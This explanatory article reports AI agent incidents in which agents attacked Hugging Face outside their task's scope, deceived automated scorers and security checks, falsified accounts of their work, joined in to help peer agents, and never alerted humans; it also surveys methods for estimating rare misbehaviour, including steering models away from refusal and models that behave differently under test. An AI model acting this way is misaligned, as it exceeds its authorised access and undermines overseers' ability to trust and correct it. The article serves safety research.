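The agents did not appear to want to damage Hugging Face, but they knew what they were doing. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Some agents acted on ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulative. But such doubts rarely stopped the hacking. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human,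 and none did.

Whether the attack was malign depends on what counts as oversight. Agents often reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer and getting past automated security checks, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications of what an agent had done. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. But developers rely on automated checks to supervise agents at this scale, so it makes sense to treat deceiving those checks as an attempt to escape oversight, which would make the attack malign.

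The agents also went beyond their assigned tasks in a way that Anthropic's models did not. Some took a serious risk of failing their own task to gather information for the others, and 21 of the 100 agents cited helping their peers as a reason for joining. An OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, so training may explain this behaviour, but the investigators did not examine that possibility.

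Their account of motive rests mostly on the agents' written reasoning, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. They could not replay the decisive moments with altered evidence, because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, even from its own researchers. But the agents often wrote things that counted against them. An agent inventing an excuse would probably not write that it knew the attack was out of scope.

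The investigators also had so much material that they had to rely on AI analysts running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These analysts often took the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent gave a malicious contribution a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no sign that the analysts were lying, but could not rule it out.

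OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

### Judging conduct when belief is unclear

AISI's August analysis of what its agent believed gave "a mixed picture", but AISI still considered the behaviour worth attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new". In their later alignment analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues likewise advised evaluators to count such conduct as evidence of alignment failure, even if the model calls the situation a simulation.

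Anthropic could have avoided its July mistake by following this advice. The drawback is that some honest errors will look like alignment failures, and a developer might retrain a model when only a test needed fixing. Still, it is safer to start with the worse label and improve it if experiments support the innocent explanation, because a developer that starts with the better label has less reason to run those experiments.

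### What the incidents say about AI agents

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. AI systems have long achieved stated goals through shortcuts their designers did not intend. She thinks saying an AI has "gone rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident, and that the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

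Human decisions contributed to all these cases, from the faulty set-up of Anthropic's tests to the disabled safeguards in AISI's. AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

But a request to hack does not explain why the agents attacked outsiders. OpenAI instructed its agents to exploit one particular weakness in the target, and many of them worked hard to get around that restriction. Some of AISI's agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Anthropic's replays also show that some models hold back where others proceed.

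Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, takes the incidents "extremely seriously". He told Scientific American that agents had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. Because models from several developers did this, he suspects a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. He says the companies have a huge financial incentive to prevent such behaviour but have not managed to, though he thinks the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

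The similarity between developers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these incidents came from hacking tests with reduced safeguards and inadequate monitoring. Several also involved tasks that the agents could not complete. Similar conditions could produce similar conduct in models that would behave differently elsewhere. Mythos 5.1's better results also suggest that training can reduce the problem, although the model still takes severely harmful actions in a third of simulated runs.

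Mitchell and Hobbhahn are partly answering different questions, since an incident can result from both a careless test and a reckless model. But their explanations lead to different expectations about what agents would do if developers isolated their tests properly and stated the limits clearly. Agents should mostly stay within those limits if the set-up was the main cause, but keep looking for ways around them if the disposition is as stubborn as Hobbhahn suspects.

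OpenAI did not describe its own incident as harmless. It said the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, called the attack a "warning shot". Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. That suspicion is hard to apply to AISI, a government body with no model to sell.

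The Hugging Face attack could still have been a one-off that needed an unusual combination of circumstances. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many with impossible tasks, and the agents had found a shared channel. But agents had already built an unauthorised message board during training, so the conduct that led to the attack was not new. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

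### What a wrong label does to the bound

Let m be the probability that investigators label a malign incident as benign. If they never make the opposite mistake, an incident receives a malign label with probability q(1 − m), because it must be malign and they must recognise it. For k independent incidents that all have benign labels, the 95% upper bound on q is the value that satisfies

[1 − q(1 − m)]ᵏ = 0.05

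Solving for q gives

q = [1 − 0.05^(1/k)] / (1 − m)

This is the earlier bound divided by 1 − m.

| Incidents, all labelled benign (k) | No labelling errors | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 79% | no bound |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 52% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 6.2% | 9.9% |

With ten incidents, an error probability m of one half doubles the bound from 26 to 52 per cent. With three, any m above about 37 per cent raises the formula's result above 100 per cent, so the labels do not rule out every incident being malign.

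Nobody has measured m for incidents like these. Anthropic's change of view provides a rough comparison, because its first reading underestimated the models' faults in all three cases. The 95 per cent lower limit on the probability of such an error would be 37 per cent if the cases were independent, but the same company used the same kind of evidence each time. Overlooking recklessness is also a different error from overlooking an aim to deceive. Investigators may be more likely to overlook an aim to deceive, because a deceptive model has a reason to write innocent explanations for them to find.

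Even a small chance of misjudging an incident can matter. After the July review, the earlier assessor who was equally sure of the incident rate and the malign share expected 0.66 malign incidents per million runs. If this assessor now thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the three incidents was malign, the estimate doubles to about 1.3 per million.

More incidents reduce the effect of labelling errors only if the errors are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the investigators' method cannot recognise malign incidents at all. Even if every incident were malign, there would be a chance of at least 10% that all of them were labelled benign, however many there were. That exceeds 5%, so no number of benign labels could give a 95% upper bound below 100% on the share of incidents that are malign.

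A second investigation can help if it fails in different ways from the first. If two teams each miss half of all malign incidents independently, together they miss a quarter, and the upper bound on the malign share after ten incidents judged benign falls from 52 to 35 per cent. The second team adds nothing if both believe the same misleading written reasoning. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents will therefore be most useful where it tests the models' explanations by other means, such as new replays.

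## Can rare misbehaviour be estimated without waiting for it to happen?

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, a tester needs 1/p runs on average to see the misbehaviour once, so a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about a million runs. Measuring the rate takes many more. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) say in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a standard error of 10 per cent for a one-in-a-billion event would take about 100 billion runs.

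A tester with access to the probabilities a language model calculates as it writes can work out the chance of a particular output, even if the model never produces it. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in an output gives the chance of the whole output. For example, an output of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a chance of one in 10 billion.

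Misbehaviour usually takes too many forms for anyone to add up all their probabilities. GPT-2, a small early model, chooses each token from 50,257 options, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the total probability of misbehaviour from a manageable number of outputs.

### Elicitation probabilities

An early paper, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimates how often random inputs would make a small model choose one particular token. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies behaviours that developers worry about, such as giving out dangerous instructions. It defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour.

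Suppose two models each answer 1,000 queries without misbehaving. For one, the highest elicitation probability among those queries is one in a billion, and for the other it is one in 100. The rule of three gives both models the same upper bound on their rate of misbehaviour, although the second was much more likely to misbehave.

With more queries, the riskiest one is likely to be riskier. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A developer can measure Q(100) or Q(1,000) in a test but wants to know Q(100,000) or more. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

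ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which spreads the values between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. They then use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. They assume that the scores follow the *Gumbel* shape, in which the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. A fraction 1/n of queries lies above Q(n), so the score of Q(n) must rise in a straight line with ln n:

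ψ(n) = c + d × ln n

Converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

−ln Q(n) = e^(−c) × n^(−d)

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose Q(100) is 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the power law holds, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78, so Q(10,000) is about 1 in 460 and Q(100,000) is about 1 in 60. A developer who sampled one output from each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

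Many small probabilities can also add up. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries at 1 in 100,000 each, this comes to 63 per cent, although no single query looks dangerous.

### How good the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each. For each query they used, they calculated the chance that the model under test would answer with one particular sentence of harmful instructions. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

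These forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 per cent and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time.

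The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, for instance by seeking power or avoiding being shut down, and varied the standing instructions that tell the model what job it is doing. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The paper gives larger errors, 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, for cases in which no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because the test gave no warning.

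Relying on one fixed sentence is a weakness, since a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for key terms. The straight-line pattern still often held, and in 75 per cent of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

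None of the tests extrapolated the line by more than about three orders of magnitude. A developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion real ones would have to extrapolate it by six, using ten data points.

### Making the behaviour common

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event more common and then correcting for that change. Suppose an agent misbehaves only if it takes three wrong steps in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the chance of all three is one in a million. A tester modifies the agent so that each wrong step has a probability of 1 in 2, which raises the chance of all three to 1 in 8. About ten of 80 runs of the modified agent will then show the misbehaviour.

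The tester then gives each of those ten runs a weight equal to its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the modified one. Here that is (0.01 / 0.5)³, or 8 in a million. Adding the ten weights and dividing by the 80 runs gives one in a million, the correct answer. In general, if x₁ to x_N are the sampled runs, h(x) is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the original and modified probabilities, the estimate is

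(1/N) × [h(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_N) p(x_N)/q(x_N)]

*Multilevel splitting* leaves the agent unchanged and breaks the event into stages. The tester starts 1,000 runs, of which about ten take the first wrong step. The tester copies those ten until there are 1,000 again and lets the copies continue, and about ten of them take the second wrong step. After one more round, the tester multiplies the three fractions, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, and again gets one in a million. This takes about 3,000 partial runs instead of a million full ones, but the tester needs a way to tell which runs are heading towards misbehaviour.

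Importance sampling can go badly wrong if the modified agent misses a way of misbehaving. Suppose the original agent also misbehaves by a second route, with a probability of 9 in a million, and the modification does not make that route any more common. The true rate is then 10 in a million. The 80 runs will almost certainly show only the first route, so the tester will estimate one in a million and see no sign of a problem. If the second route did turn up once, that run would have a weight of 1 and push the estimate above 1 per cent, more than 1,000 times too high.

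### Steering a model towards harm

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five openly available models. They first showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1 to 27 per cent.

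To build the modified model, the researchers recorded the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. Removing too much would make the weights unstable, so the researchers could also blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings in a pilot on a tenth of the requests.

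The method's estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples at that rate have a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful answer. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

Direct counts can check these estimates only down to about 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 samples cannot measure anything rarer. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and nobody has confirmed those directly.

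Perhaps the most important result is that a small change in wording can greatly raise the estimated risk. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a slight rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests supports the general pattern. With 100 samples per request, the original wording drew a harmful answer from Phi-4 for 5 per cent of them, and the riskiest rewording did so for 31 per cent. A very low estimate for one request is therefore poor evidence about similar ones.

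Angell and colleagues also used their estimates in place of the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used. If a fraction F of test queries have elicitation probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one test query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 1,000 new queries have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues applied this formula to 30 per cent of their rewritten requests to forecast the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were close. This simpler calculation can't estimate the chance of a query riskier than any in the test, so larger extrapolations still need something like the Gumbel line.

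### Running safety training backwards

Developers often want to know whether safety training has made a failure rarer, and by how much. They can't learn this from seeing zero failures both before and after training. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the training itself to estimate the change.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B was trained to write code that compares two secret codes safely. The model fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, because the test's running time can leak information about the secret. Neither the original nor the trained model would typically fail even once in 2,000 runs.

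The researchers compare the log-probability of every possible next token before and after training, then apply the difference in reverse. A setting, α, controls how far they go. An α of −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and positive values move the model further in the unsafe direction. In the example, 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures at α = 4.5.

They then need to know how fast failures become rarer as α goes back down. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing outputs. It follows that the slope of ln P equals the average slope of the log-probabilities of individual failing outputs, which the researchers can calculate from token probabilities they already have. One batch therefore provides both a failure rate and a slope, s, and the estimate at any other setting β is

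ln P(β) = ln P(α) + (β − α) × s

If 10 per cent of outputs fail at a setting of 4, and failures become ten times rarer with each unit closer to the trained model, then the trained model, five units away, fails once in a million runs.

The straight line stops fitting where nearly every output fails, because the failure rate can barely rise further. To avoid that region, the researchers first scan many settings and measure how much the outputs differ from the original model's, which requires no grading.

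They tested the method on 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurement, down to rates of a few in 100,000. Each batch needed about 1,000 graded runs plus the ungraded scan, whereas direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands of graded runs.

For short pieces of code, which could fail in only one way, importance sampling with a graded pilot was more accurate than the straight line, with a typical error of 19 per cent against 36, but it needed about four times as many graded runs. For longer code, importance sampling had the missed-route problem. In one task, its estimate from the same batch was about 1 per cent of the true rate, because none of the programs that failed in the amplified batch matched the ones the trained model wrote when it failed. The straight line's estimate for that task was only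 31 per cent too high. In another task, importance sampling's estimate was 11 times too high.

The straight line also had bad misses, one about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling did better when the amplified batch contained nearly all the ways of failing, but a tester can't know whether it does without first collecting the rare failures directly. A large gap between the two estimates is at least a warning. The comparison doesn't show how Angell and colleagues' steered models would have done, because Reichherzer and colleagues used their own way of amplifying failures throughout. They also tested only Qwen3-8B, on short programming tasks.

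### Other methods from 2026

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model until the behaviour becomes common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original would produce it. This doesn't require examples of the behaviour, only something that training can increase, such as the probability of a certain word. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly cut an output at some point and let the model rewrite the rest, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that favours extreme results.

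*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its text. At each level, the activity has to come closer to the point where the model would choose a given token. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the tree of possible outputs for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities.

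| Work | Models | What the researchers estimated | Savings and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | 319 events, mostly the appearance of a given token, as rare as 1 in a billion | For events of 1 to 10 in 100 million, about 1,100 runs instead of 92 million to come within a factor of ten 95% of the time; about a 950-fold saving with training costs included |
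| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | How often children's stories are very hard to read, or have a very high or low probability | In Yang and colleagues' comparison, no hits for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | Models with one, two and four layers | How often random inputs make a given token the model's first choice, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Less bias than the best earlier method, but more scatter between tokens |
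| Nazeri and colleagues | Phi-4 and Llama models | The chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt | Usually a lower bound above zero from about 1,000 tokens, where direct sampling gives zero; upper bounds of about 4 to 28% |

The very large reductions in compute in the first row come from unusually simple events. Yang and colleagues chose these events because the token probabilities also give a reliable true rate for comparison. When an event required three tokens in a set order, compute fell by at most 35-fold, including training, and when the order didn't matter, by at most 11-fold. For the most common of these events, direct sampling used less compute.

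Parulekar and Liu also propose a way to score such methods. Estimating a real risk as zero is a serious mistake, but the usual scores either become infinite at zero or penalise underestimates too lightly. Their score stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With roughly equal penalties for both errors, their splitting method scored as well as or better than an earlier method that tends to overestimate. With heavier penalties for underestimates, the earlier method scored better. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably want the heavier penalties, but one choosing which faults to repair first might not.

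Unlike the other methods, the one from Nazeri and colleagues gives a guaranteed lower bound. It adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds, so the total can't exceed the true probability, however poor the search. But a lower bound can only prove that a model is unsafe, because the search may have missed other harmful branches. For one prompt about explosives, they showed that the probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.2 3B was at least 4 in 10 million. The upper bound, from ordinary sampling, was 5 per cent, more than 100,000 times as high.

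### Where these methods stop

All these methods need a precise definition of the behaviour and a reliable way to recognise it. In several of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. Angell and colleagues used AI judges, which make mistakes. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag an output, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would make a one-in-a-million behaviour look about 100 times too common. A judge that misses well-hidden sabotage would make sabotage look too rare, and more samples would not correct either error.

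Most of the experiments also used short answers to a single prompt. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound as the run gets longer. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, like Mythos 5's, making each action 1 per cent more likely would change the weight by a factor of about 160 million. For longer interactions, the tester must also simulate whatever responds to the model. Angell and colleagues suggest a simulated user for conversations, but testing an agent would require simulating the internet, a company or a team of other agents.

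Access is another obstacle, because the methods need a model's token probabilities and most also need its weights. Companies seldom give outsiders the weights of their best models. Jones and colleagues could test Claude because several of them worked at Anthropic.

A forecast also applies only to the distribution of inputs it was based on. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. Even a perfect forecast for the situations Anthropic had in mind would not have covered the July break-ins, because Anthropic had no reason to include accidental internet access in its test inputs.

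Real transcripts are a better source of inputs than a developer's imagination. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing queries from past use and tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is deployed. For agents, a developer could take points in uneventful runs where a forbidden command was possible and calculate how likely the model was to issue it. Across 141,006 runs, this would be more informative than a count of incidents, because it would distinguish runs that were never close to going wrong from runs that ended well by luck. It would still cover only situations that had already arisen.

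A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test poses a harder problem. Suppose it would sabotage one in 100 real tasks but only one in a billion of the tasks it recognises as tests. A tester using recognisable tests could artificially raise the rate of sabotage, correct perfectly for the increase, and arrive at an estimate of one in a billion. That estimate would be accurate for tests but 10 million times too low for real tasks. To measure the rate for real tasks, the tester needs inputs that the model cannot distinguish from real use.
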